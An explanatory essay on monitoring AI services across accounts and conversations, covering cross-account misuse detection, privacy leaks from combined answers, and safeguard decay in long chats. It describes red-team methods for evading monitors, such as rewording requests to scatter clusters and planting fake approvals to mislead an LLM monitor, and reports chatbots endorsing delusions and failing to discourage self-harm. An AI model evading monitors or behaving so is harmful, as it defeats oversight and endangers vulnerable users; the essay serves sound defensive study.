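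The prompt in step 5 tells the language model to treat similar behaviour in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session. It also tells the model not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security competitions, and to treat the text it reads as untrusted.

### Why weak evidence can add up

A calculation with invented numbers shows what grouping can achieve. Suppose that 10% of innocent sessions look mildly suspicious, and 40% of an attack's sessions do. Flagging every such session would give 40% recall with a 10% false-positive rate, which is useless among a million sessions. Now suppose that a monitor has sorted the sessions into groups of 20, and flags any group in which at least seven look suspicious. If the sessions are independent, the chance of a flag is

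P(*X* ≥ 7), where *X* is binomial with 20 trials and probability 0.4 or 0.1.

The monitor would then have a 75% chance of flagging a group from an attack and a 0.24% chance of flagging an innocent group. If the 100 harmful sessions fill five of the 50,000 groups, it would flag about four of those five and about 120 innocent groups. Most flags would still be wrong, but there would be few enough for a language model to read each flagged group in full.

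The calculation makes two assumptions that favour the monitor. The first is that the grouping is correct, which an attacker has reason to prevent. The second is that innocent sessions that look suspicious are scattered at random. A monitor that clusters requests by meaning may put students on the same security course in one cluster, where their mildly suspicious scores add up just as an attacker's would. The language model then has to distinguish the class from a coordinated attack.

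### What the monitor costs

Brown and colleagues give the cost of processing one request as

*T* = O(1) + O(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *qC*.

The first term is the compute needed for the ordinary suspicion score, and it doesn't depend on the number of other users. The second is the compute needed to compare the request's *d* numbers with the centres of *M* clusters and sort the results. In the last term, *C* is the compute used by the language model that reads across accounts, and *q* is 1 if the monitor calls that model and 0 if not.

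This method needs less computation because it compares each request with *M* clusters instead of *N* earlier transcripts. With 10,000 clusters, a million requests would need at most 10 billion comparisons, a fiftieth of the 500 billion pairs. Each comparison also takes only simple arithmetic instead of a language model reading two conversations.

However, a service with more varied traffic needs more clusters, because every request unlike anything before it starts a new one. Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's memory use grew in proportion to the number of clusters. If the number of clusters grew as fast as the traffic, the total work would again rise with the square of the number of requests, though from a much lower starting point.

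In the tests, the added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic. The other 1% or so had to wait while the language model read the evidence from other accounts. On a service with a million requests a day, that would be about 10,000 requests. Many of the innocent users affected would probably be security professionals, whose work most resembles an attack, so the same people might be delayed repeatedly.

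### Results on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues hid attacks in recorded conversations from coding agents and web assistants. The attacks were attempts to solve exercises from security benchmarks, which the test policy prohibited. Harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 to 1 or 100 to 1. The researchers used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with fresh harmless traffic. The ordinary and stateful monitors both used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

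| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Innocent conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The benefit is clearest in the last two rows. To catch 85% of attacks, the ordinary monitor had to refuse something in 9.01% of innocent conversations. In a stream with 27,200 innocent conversations, that is about 2,450, compared with about 1,170 for the stateful monitor.

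The stateful monitor still raises many false alarms. That stream contained 272 harmful conversations, and even if the monitor had flagged all of them, only 19% of the conversations it interrupted would have been harmful. At the stricter setting, which refused 1.47% of innocent conversations, the share could be at most 40%. Real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. In the example with 100 harmful sessions in a million, a false-positive rate of 4.30% would interrupt about 43,000 innocent sessions.

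The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. At 100 to 1, the number of harmful steps before detection, measured near the slow end of the range, fell from 37.2 to 25.4. Part of this gain comes from catching more attacks, since recall rose from 68.3% to 85.0% and Brown and colleagues counted a missed attack as detected at its end. They report that the monitor flagged misuse before it reached the most harmful stages, but an attacker may have learned something useful in those 25 steps.

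Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over an ordinary monitor persists but narrows as innocent traffic grows very large. The table can't show how much it narrows, because the results at 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 have different false-positive rates. A plausible reason for the narrowing is that, with more innocent traffic, each cluster contains more harmless requests that happen to resemble the attack, and some of them score high enough to crowd out the real evidence. A large provider has far more traffic than these tests did, so the narrowing could matter a great deal in practice.

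The choice of innocent traffic also favours the monitor, because ordinary programming and web browsing look less like an attack than a company's own security testing does. A service with many customers who do such testing would probably have more false alarms than the table shows.

### Attackers who know how the monitor works

Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The attackers made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They could see their suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker couldn't, and they could clear the monitor's memory and start again.

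They exposed two weaknesses. First, superficial changes of wording could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, so that none gathered enough evidence to be reviewed promptly. The final version therefore checks a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Second, ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms for later users. Removing duplicates and passing on only the most suspicious examples reduced this problem.

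Some attackers planted fake approvals and fake monitor verdicts in their messages to mislead the language model monitor that reads across accounts. The monitor detected this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). Reading several users' text together may also create a new risk for innocent people, because an attacker's text could influence the verdict on someone else's request in the same cluster.

The monitor also unexpectedly helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks. People trying to get past a safeguard usually make many attempts and reuse what nearly worked, even when they change accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material built up in other sessions, whereas within a single conversation the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. A persistent attacker can therefore no longer erase the evidence of earlier failures by opening a new account.

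Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor does not solve the problem. An attacker who puts enough effort into disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. Their developers also used the attackers' findings to improve the monitor, so it could perform worse against a new group with new ideas.

### When the records look the same

Better disguise eventually makes misuse impossible to detect. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of a forbidden task. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers, or three strangers might each need one piece for their own harmless reasons. If the provider's records, including the wording, times, network addresses and payment details, are the same in both cases, no monitor can tell them apart.

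A monitor's decision depends only on the records it receives, so it must flag the accounts with the same probability in both cases:

P(flag | one attacker) = P(flag | three strangers).

The same limit applies to a monitor that reads only one exchange, but here it holds even for a monitor that reads everything the provider records. If the monitor stops 90% of these attackers, it also stops 90% of the strangers. A longer history doesn't help unless it differs between the two versions. In Bayes' rule, *L* equals 1, so the evidence doesn't change the odds. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a form of this limit for split tasks and concludes that effective defences need something more, such as reliable links between identities or a real cost for creating new ones.

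A provider can overcome the limit only by obtaining different evidence or by changing what users can do. Checking customers' identities is one way to get such evidence, though it has drawbacks.

Few real attackers will reach the limit exactly. They would need separate payment methods and network connections for every account, and would have to avoid telltale patterns in the timing of their requests. This takes money and effort, and one lapse can connect the accounts. A monitor that forces attackers to take these precautions makes misuse harder and more expensive even when it fails to detect it.

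Some attackers can disguise misuse more easily by passing on real people's requests. According to ClawBeat, some of the laboratories silently rerouted their own customers' requests to Claude. These were ordinary questions with innocent wording, so Anthropic would have to detect the rerouting from the accounts, the network or the volume of requests.

A distiller can't easily hide the volume of its requests, because training a model takes many examples. The three laboratories needed millions of exchanges, and spreading them over more accounts only gave Anthropic more accounts to connect. A cyberattack may need only a few dozen requests, and banning the accounts doesn't undo a successful break-in. Cross-account monitoring is therefore likely to work better against large-scale copying than against a small, patient group with a single target.

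## When do harmless disclosures add up to a privacy breach?

People can also work out a secret from permitted answers, sometimes with only two questions from one account. Suppose a company's assistant may tell managers payroll totals but never an individual salary. A manager asks for the total for all 40 employees and gets $2,600,000, then asks for the total for everyone except Maria and gets $2,528,000. The difference is Maria's salary, $72,000, even though each total covers at least 39 people.

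A minimum group size doesn't prevent this kind of subtraction. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* gives the example of asking how many people in a database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Encrypting the data would not help, because the leak comes from the database working correctly. Asking the same question twice can also reveal private information. Steinke's *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) describes an employer who sees only how many staff are having cancer treatment. If the number rises on the day someone joins, the employer can guess that the new employee is a patient.

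### Checking each question against earlier answers

One response is query auditing, in which a program called an auditor compares each new question with all the earlier questions and answers, and rejects the question if the combination would reveal something forbidden. In the university lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov contrasts this with offline auditing, which finds breaches only after they have happened.

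For payroll totals, the auditor can treat each answer as an equation and use ordinary algebra to see whether the equations determine anyone's salary. Yes/no facts are harder. Suppose a user asks how many people in three small groups have a medical condition, an example adapted from Shmatikov's slides:

| Group | Number with the condition |
|---|---|
| Ann, Ben and Dev | 1 |
| Ben and Cara | 1 |
| Ann and Cara | 1 |

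None of these answers alone shows who has the condition, but the last two together imply that Ann and Ben have the same status. If both had the condition, the first count would be at least two, so neither has it, which means that Cara and Dev do. An auditor using ordinary algebra would miss this, because the equations also have fractional solutions, such as 0.25 for Ann and Ben, 0.75 for Cara and 0.5 for Dev.

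The auditor could instead try every combination of yes and no, but 40 people have about a trillion combinations, and each extra person doubles the number. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan showed that auditing sums of yes/no facts is coNP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Krokhin (2008) identifies the classes of statistical question that an auditor can check efficiently and shows that, if a plausible conjecture holds, all the others are coNP-complete too.

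These results concern the worst cases, so an auditor may still be able to handle many real sets of questions. It can also use a stricter test that is easy to run. The auditor tries to match each person who has the condition with one who doesn't, so that every question covers both members of a pair or neither. Swapping the two would leave all the answers unchanged, so the answers can't show which of them has the condition. But the auditor will refuse some safe questions because it can't find such pairs for them.

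Refusing to answer a question can reveal private information. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Nissim, a user knows that three colleagues' bonuses add up to 15 (say, $15,000) and asks for the highest. The auditor looks up the answer but refuses to give it because it would reveal somebody's bonus. If the highest bonus had been more than $5,000, the answer wouldn't have shown whose it was, and the auditor would have given it. The user can therefore conclude that all three received exactly $5,000.

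Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy in 2005 called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to answer a new question without looking at the true answer, and refuses if any data consistent with the earlier answers would make the new answer revealing. The auditor would therefore refuse to give the highest bonus whatever the bonuses were, so users would learn nothing from the refusal.

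This makes refusals more common, and for yes/no facts it can rule out answers altogether. If a count equals the size of the group, it reveals that everyone in the group has the condition. Before the auditor has answered any queries, any group's count could equal its size, so an auditor that tolerates no possible leak must refuse the first count and every later one.

The auditor also has to check each request against the right history of earlier questions. If the manager asks for one payroll total and a colleague asks for the other, an auditor that keeps a separate history for each account will allow both. It could pool all the histories, but then one department's harmless questions might block an answer that another department needs.

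### A budget for answers

Differential privacy removes the need to decide which combinations of questions are safe. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) describes the basic method, which is to compute the true answer and add a random number from a carefully chosen distribution.

Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person's record. A randomised answering program *K* gives ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

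Pr[*K*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*K*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

In other words, any answer would have been almost as likely without any one person's record. If ε is 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that Maria's record was in the database could be at most about 52.5% sure after seeing the answer, whatever else the observer knew.

The noise must be large enough to hide the largest change one person can make to the answer. In the standard method, its average size is that maximum change divided by ε. One person changes a count by 1, so with ε at 0.1 the reported count is off by 10 on average. For a payroll total where salaries can reach $200,000, the average error at the same ε is $2 million, which makes the total for Maria's company useless. For an employer with 100,000 staff and the same average salary, that error would be only about 0.03% of the total.

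If users could ask without limit, they could repeat one question many times and average the noise away. The program therefore needs a budget. Under what Steinke calls basic composition, the privacy cost of *k* replies with independent noise is at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ.

Ten replies with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 1.0. As with independent clues that link accounts, each reply can multiply the observer's odds by at most exp(ε), and multiplying these factors adds their exponents. The observer who started at 50% confidence could therefore reach 73%.

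A company can fix the privacy budget in advance and stop answering when it runs out. To give 40 replies instead of ten on a budget of 1.0, it would have to make the noise in each reply four times as large. The program needs to store only a running total, as with a daily transfer limit, without working out how questions might combine.

The sum is a worst case. Steinke shows that no better guarantee is possible for some data, but that the worst outcomes are very rare. In his example, they occur only when the noise in every reply falls on the same side. With ten replies, this happens about once in 1,000 times. A company that accepts a tiny chance of exceeding the limit can therefore give more replies without raising it.

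The guarantee holds even if separate organisations don't coordinate, but their privacy losses still add up. If five organisations each release data about the same person with a privacy loss of 1.0, the total can reach 5.0. An observer's confidence in a guess about that person could then rise from 50% to more than 99%. The guarantee would still be formally valid but would protect the person very little.

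Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question and mentions values from 0.01 to about 1.1. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use differential privacy, but NIST, the US standards agency, says a lack of standards can make it hard to use well. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) offers advice on judging vendors' claims.

### Why ordinary conversation doesn't fit the budget

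An assistant that reports only noisy counts could work within such a budget, but one that answers in sentences mostly can't. Differential privacy hides the influence of any one person's record, but a user who asks "When is my appointment?" wants an answer that depends entirely on one record. Under the definition, if the assistant could never quote the user's booking code without that record, quoting it even once with the record would exceed any finite budget.

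It's also unclear what noise would mean for a sentence. Noise can change a count by three and leave it usable, but text has no numerical value to change. For outputs like text, Dwork describes a method that chooses at random among the possible outputs and favours the better ones. The method needs a score for every possible output and a limit on how far one person's record can change any score. That limit seems hard to calculate for an e-mail about a hospital visit.

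Even for statistics, the guarantee doesn't cover every harm. In Dwork's example, someone knows that Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database reveals that average, they learn Turing's height, even if Turing isn't in the database. An assistant that remembers its conversations can face a similar problem, because a general fact may reveal something private when combined with a personal one it stored weeks earlier.

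### What an assistant's memory reveals

Yang and colleagues built their 288 synthetic cases around this problem. In the example of the appointment date, the programme code and the public directory entry, checking each record as the assistant stores it reveals nothing wrong. The date is harmless when the user mentions it, and the directory entry that explains the code may not arrive until a later session.

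The MemJoin benchmark tests whether an assistant states the private fact during an ordinary task that doesn't need it, such as preparing a packing list for the next appointment. Six memory systems processed the sessions in order, selected what to store and then retrieved up to five items for the task. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote all the answers, with instructions not to include private facts that the task didn't need. It attempted each task three times, and a case counted as a disclosure if at least two answers stated the service, place and date and connected them to the right person.

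The model disclosed the private fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. It did so in 22.9% of cases when it received the full text of all the sessions, and in none when it received no history. Other models also disclosed some private facts with every memory system, in 0.7% to 20.1% of cases.

The memory systems look safer than the full history partly because they lose information. LangMem had the lowest disclosure rate, but all three details reached the model in only 60% of its trials. When they did, 13.8% of the answers disclosed the private fact, close to the 14.4% for A-Mem, the system with the highest overall rate. Disclosure rose for all six systems when the model received everything in the memory store instead of five items. Improving an assistant's recall could therefore make its privacy worse.

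Missing information doesn't explain the whole difference. A-Mem and MemGPT always delivered the service, the place and the date, yet they still led to fewer disclosures than the full history. Yang and colleagues suspected that the clues connecting the records also mattered. They replaced names and identifiers that appeared in several records with labels unique to each clause, and compared 207 cases in which all three details remained visible:

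| What the model received | Cases disclosed before | Cases disclosed after |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem's records | 16.4% | 7.7% |
| MemGPT's records | 15.0% | 1.9% |
| The original sessions as separate items | 25.6% | 8.7% |

A monitor searching these records for sensitive details would have found the same ones before and after the change, even though the risk had fallen by at least half.

Yang and colleagues also compared five ways to reduce disclosure:

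| Change | A-Mem: cases disclosed | A-Mem: tasks completed | MemGPT: cases disclosed | MemGPT: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% | 5.9% | 20.9% |
| Masking personal details | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Removing connecting clues | 5.6% | 19.2% | 1.4% | 20.6% |
| Retrieving only one record | 0% | 13.2% | 0% | 16.0% |
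| Filtering the finished answer | 0% | 27.8% | 0.3% | 28.1% |

Masking was very effective but left the assistant unable to do most of the tasks it could do before. Removing the connecting clues made the model refuse about twice as often and give less helpful answers on tasks that depended on the content of the records, though this seems a very small loss compared with masking. An assistant's job may depend on the same connections that an outsider would need to work out the secret.

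The filter has the best figures in the table, but its results might not carry over to a real product. It was a separate model that was given information about what the assistant could share in each task, which a company would have to supply. The rise in completed tasks came mainly from tasks that counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details. Completion rates were also low throughout, so the trade-off might differ for a more capable model. Yang and colleagues haven't yet tested with real users or had people systematically check the grading.

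### What a research agent's searches reveal

The filter could work because the whole secret appeared in one answer, but a research agent can give a secret away without stating it in one place. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that read a company's private documents and also search the public web. It assumes that an observer, such as the search provider, sees every web search in order but none of the documents or answers. The observer may be able to piece together a private fact from searches that each look harmless, which is known as the mosaic effect.

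In one example, an agent working for a company called Lee's Market needs the company's online traffic growth for 2020, which is in the private documents. The agent searches the web for this figure twice, then starts searching for a public fact that involves 15%. The observer can infer that the agent has found the growth figure and that it was 15%.

The benchmark has 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which one answer is needed for the next. Most alternate between private documents and the web. After each run, a language model acting as the observer was given only the searches. It made two attempts to recover the company's private facts, one by answering questions about them and one without any questions. Gurung and colleagues counted a run as leaking if either attempt was at least partly right. Because the questions point the observer towards the secrets, this measure may overstate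 what an outsider would discover unaided.

They then trained a small agent, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways:

| Version of the agent | Tasks fully solved | Runs that leaked | Web searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained only to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained with a privacy penalty as well | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for task success alone made the leaks worse, probably in part because the agent searched almost twice as often. The privacy penalty removed most of the leaks and lowered task success by about one percentage point.

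To calculate the penalty, Gurung and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability *P* that a set of searches leaks a private fact. Let *w* be the latest batch of searches, and let *W* be that batch together with those for the current question and the one before it. The penalty is the larger of

max(0, *P*(*w*) − 0.5)

and

max(0, *P*(*W*) − max(*P*(*W* without *w*), 0.5)).

The first formula penalises a batch that is revealing in itself, and the second penalises a batch for what it adds to the earlier ones. Suppose the classifier gives the latest batch 0.2 on its own, the earlier batches 0.4 and all of them together 0.8. The first formula gives zero and the second gives 0.3, so the agent is penalised for a batch that looks harmless on its own. If the earlier batches had already scored 0.8, the latest one would have added nothing and received no penalty.

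The agent trained this way still searched more often than the original, but it named the company in 16.8% of its searches, down from 42.9%, and included a percentage in 5.3%, down from 17.3%. An observer could still see what the agent was looking up but would find it harder to tell whose information it was. This fits MemJoin's finding that disclosure falls when the connecting clues disappear.

A prompt warning the original agent about the risk was much less effective, and 25.5% of runs still leaked. The prompt mainly made the agent search less, and its effect varied widely between models. Combining the penalty with the removal of every named person, place and organisation from the searches reduced leakage to 1.1%, but the agent solved only 52.6% of the tasks.

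The measured leak rate also depends on which model acts as the observer. The main results use StepFun-3.5-Flash, which also labelled the classifier's training examples. On 100 of the tasks, Gurung and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.7, which played no part in the training. It found leaks in 52.0% of the original agent's runs (StepFun found 38.3%), 75.7% after training for success alone (StepFun 49.7%) and 14.3% after training with the penalty (StepFun 7.3%). The ranking is the same with both observers, but Claude, the stronger one, found leaks in about twice as many of the privacy-trained agent's runs.

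The experiments covered only three fictional companies and trained only agents with at most 7 billion parameters. They also assumed that the observer sees every search for one task and nothing else. A real search provider might see only some of an agent's queries, or see them mixed with other users' queries.

### Several agents and one questioner

A company may also divide its information among several agents, so that the one handling purchases can't see the insurance records. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) shows how a questioner can get around this by combining the agents' answers. In its example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another matches them to purchases, and a third knows about insurance claims. The questioner learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test,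 and may be worried about his heart.

Patil and colleagues tested 119 such scenarios, including harmless ones in which the questioner also had to combine several agents' answers. The questioner was a language model with a correct plan of what to ask, so the tests show roughly how much could leak to someone who already knows where to look. Each agent could answer or refuse. The defences differed in what the agents knew and how they decided:

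- **Plain reasoning.** The agent thinks step by step about its own data.
- **List of combinations.** It also has a list of facts that would be sensitive together.
- **Own history.** It has the list and a record of the questions it has already received.
- **Guessing intent.** It also estimates what the questioner already knows and is trying to find out.
- **Repeated votes.** With the list and its own history, it votes several times on each question, and one vote against is enough for a refusal.
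- **Pooled history.** The agents share their records of questions and answers and all vote, and one vote against is again enough.

The table gives the results for agents based on Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, in that order:

| Defence | Attacks that failed | Harmless tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1 / 34.1 / 70.5% | 68.9 / 65.9 / 63.6% |
| List of combinations | 35.8 / 33.7 / 75.9% | 76.4 / 67.3 / 64.4% |
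| Own history | 29.8 / 39.1 / 92.1% | 64.4 / 73.9 / 64.0% |
| Guessing intent | 88.8 / 96.6 / 94.2% | 57.1 / 52.9 / 61.6% |
| Repeated votes | 97.1 / 92.7 / 81.1% | 57.4 / 61.0 / 65.6% |
| Pooled history | 86.5 / 89.9 / 88.0% | 70.2 / 69.7 / 66.3% |

With plain reasoning, the Qwen agents offered no real protection. Attacks failed 31.1% of the time, but harmless tasks failed just as often, so many of the attacks probably failed because the questioner or the agents made ordinary mistakes. The same is true of Gemini, where both failure rates were 34.1%.

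Guessing intent stopped most attacks, but on Qwen and Gemini it also stopped many harmless tasks. Pooling the histories let more of the harmless tasks through, and Patil and colleagues consider it the best balance overall.

The evidence that agents need to see each other's records is weaker than this suggests. Averaging each defence's two percentages gives pooled history 78.4% on Qwen and repeated votes 77.3%, although repeated votes used only one agent's records. On Gemini, the averages were 79.8% for pooled history and 76.9% for repeated votes. On GPT-5, an agent with its own history did slightly better than pooled history, at 78.0% against 77.2%. With so few scenarios, chance could explain differences of this size. GPT-5's large improvement once it had its own history also suggests that a capable model can infer a good deal from the questions it receives.

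None of the defences was reliable. The best result was 61.8% on a stricter measure, which requires the agents to both block an attack and complete the matching harmless task. All the defences except plain reasoning also had the list of sensitive combinations. Nobody could have written such a list in advance for the cases in MemJoin, because the later records didn't exist yet.

Patil and colleagues note that training each agent with differential privacy wouldn't prevent these leaks. Such training protects the examples a model learned from, but not a customer table that it reads while answering. The leaks are consistent with Steinke's claim that separate data holders don't need to coordinate, because his result applies to holders that add noise to their answers, and these agents give exact answers.

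### Checking records, messages or the whole

A check run each time the assistant writes a record can catch an outright secret, such as a diagnosis, but not a date that becomes sensitive only after a later conversation. A company could mask every detail that might later become sensitive, but in Yang and colleagues' tests, the assistant then failed most of the tasks it had been able to complete.

A check on each outgoing message is more useful when one message contains the whole secret. The filter in those tests stopped nearly all disclosures without reading any earlier session, because the assistant had already put the service, the place and the date together. An investigator would need the full history to prove that only the combination revealed the secret, but the filter could block the answer without it. The same kind of check would miss the third search about Lee's Market, or an agent's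 answer about one customer's purchases.

When harmless disclosures can add up to a breach, the monitor has to consider everything that one recipient has received. This is fairly easy for a single research agent, since its log contains all its searches and a small classifier can score them together. For several agents, somebody has to combine the logs, which creates a new collection of sensitive records. If the agents belong to different companies, combining the logs may be impossible. Recipients can also share what they learn, so the monitor has to work out which recipients are connected, as it has to link accounts when an attack is spread over many of them.

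Even a complete log doesn't show what the recipient learned elsewhere, such as from a public directory. Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever the recipient already knows, but the method is practical mainly for statistics about large groups. For free text, a company can limit which facts an assistant brings together, leave identifying details out of its searches, or use information-flow control, which restricts where data from a given source may go. In tests, the first two measures led to fewer leaks, but neither sets an upper limit on what a well-informed observer could still work out.

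## How can slow harm to one person, or unequal treatment of many, be checked?

Some global rules concern a total, such as the effect of months of conversation on one user. Others concern a comparison, such as whether a lender's system treats applicants in the same circumstances alike. Neither kind involves a secret or a hidden plan.

Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every evening about quarrels with friends. Each reply is sympathetic and sensible, but after six months the user hardly sees anyone and gets upset whenever the service is down. The company may have a rule against making users emotionally dependent, but no single reply breaks it. Linking the conversations is fairly easy, because the user has one account and no reason to hide. It is harder to decide how much dependence is too much, and to find out whether the chatbot caused it.

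### When safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

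This failure differs from slow harm, as in the example of the lonely user, where no single answer breaks a local rule. Here the late answer does break one, and the length of the conversation only makes the breach more likely. A classifier that reads every answer could catch it, although OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured how conversation length affects models' replies, using real chats from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, such as delusions, from using chatbots. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, most about 20 messages long. At each of the user's messages, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point and collected its reply. They didn't add the reply to the conversation, so every model was given the same history. A second model checked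 the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages in front of these stretches of conversation, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Each extra 100 messages also raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, even after they allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. The judge matched human labels only 77.9% of the time, so the rates are uncertain. The increase is more credible because the same judge scored the short and long versions, unless the judge is less accurate on long histories.

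Newer models were not reliably better. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of delusional replies rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The chatbots in the original transcripts gave such replies 86.2% of the time, but Moore and colleagues had picked these stretches because the chatbot behaved badly in them, so almost any second attempt would look better. A fairer baseline for GPT-5.4 is the 50.3% rate on the rerun for GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies.

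### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has revised ChatGPT several times since its admission. In September 2025, it said it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and introduce parental controls (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an October update cut undesired responses by 65–80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that compliance with OpenAI's standard on emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97%, and that the company put reliability in long conversations above 95%.

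That figure is hard to reconcile with a 30% failure rate on self-harm, but the two tests differ. Moore and colleagues used conversations that had already gone wrong and scored each reply for one behaviour, while OpenAI wrote its own test cases and standard. The replies in *DelusionEval* also came from models without the memory and other features of a finished product.

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the "safety summaries" that OpenAI introduced in May 2026. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Like the monitor for the shipping rule, this system carries a small summary forward instead of the whole history, but here a model has to predict which details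 will matter.

In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an error in a note can affect every later conversation that uses it.

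The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional dependence, which may never produce a moment of acute danger that a note could record.

### What a week of conversations can show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for slower kinds of harm in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They studied what they call "disempowerment", in which a user comes to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

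A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of the three kinds of harm in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, reliance and vulnerability. The researchers worked from summaries of groups of conversations and didn't read users' messages without permission.

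The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a belief in a government plot. It appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software.

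These are mostly rates of potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of a distorted view of reality in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted action in 0.018%. They regard these as lower bounds, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

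The ratings are less precise than the decimals suggest. The model's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but two ratings chosen at random from four levels would be that close 62.5% of the time. The first model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating.

For slow harm, the bigger problem is that privacy restrictions limited the study to single transcripts. A rate of 0.076% means 760 severe conversations in a million, which could come from 760 people with one each or from 20 people with 38 each. The second case is much more worrying for those 20 people. The study would also miss someone who had only mild conversations but had them every evening for a year.

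Users' ratings are not a reliable way to detect harm. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. The share of such conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't claim to know why, and the kinds of people who leave feedback may also have changed.

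### Why records can't establish the cause

Even a complete record of one user's conversations is not enough to establish whether the chatbot caused harm. If the lonely user's messages become sadder and more frequent over six months, the chatbot may have made things worse, or it may have slowed a decline that had another cause. Growing loneliness may have led the user to talk to it more, or an illness may have caused both the sadness and the extra conversations.

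Let *Y*(1) be a person's wellbeing after six months with the chatbot and *Y*(0) their wellbeing after the same six months without it. The chatbot's effect on that person is

*Y*(1) − *Y*(0),

and nobody can observe both. A tester who wants to know whether an assistant's answer depended on a confidential file can change the file and ask again, but can't give a person the same six months twice.

Researchers can estimate the average effect by assigning people to groups at random. With enough people, the groups will be similar at the start in loneliness, health and everything else, so a difference at the end that is too large to be explained by chance is evidence of an effect. The result is an average across everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show who was harmed.

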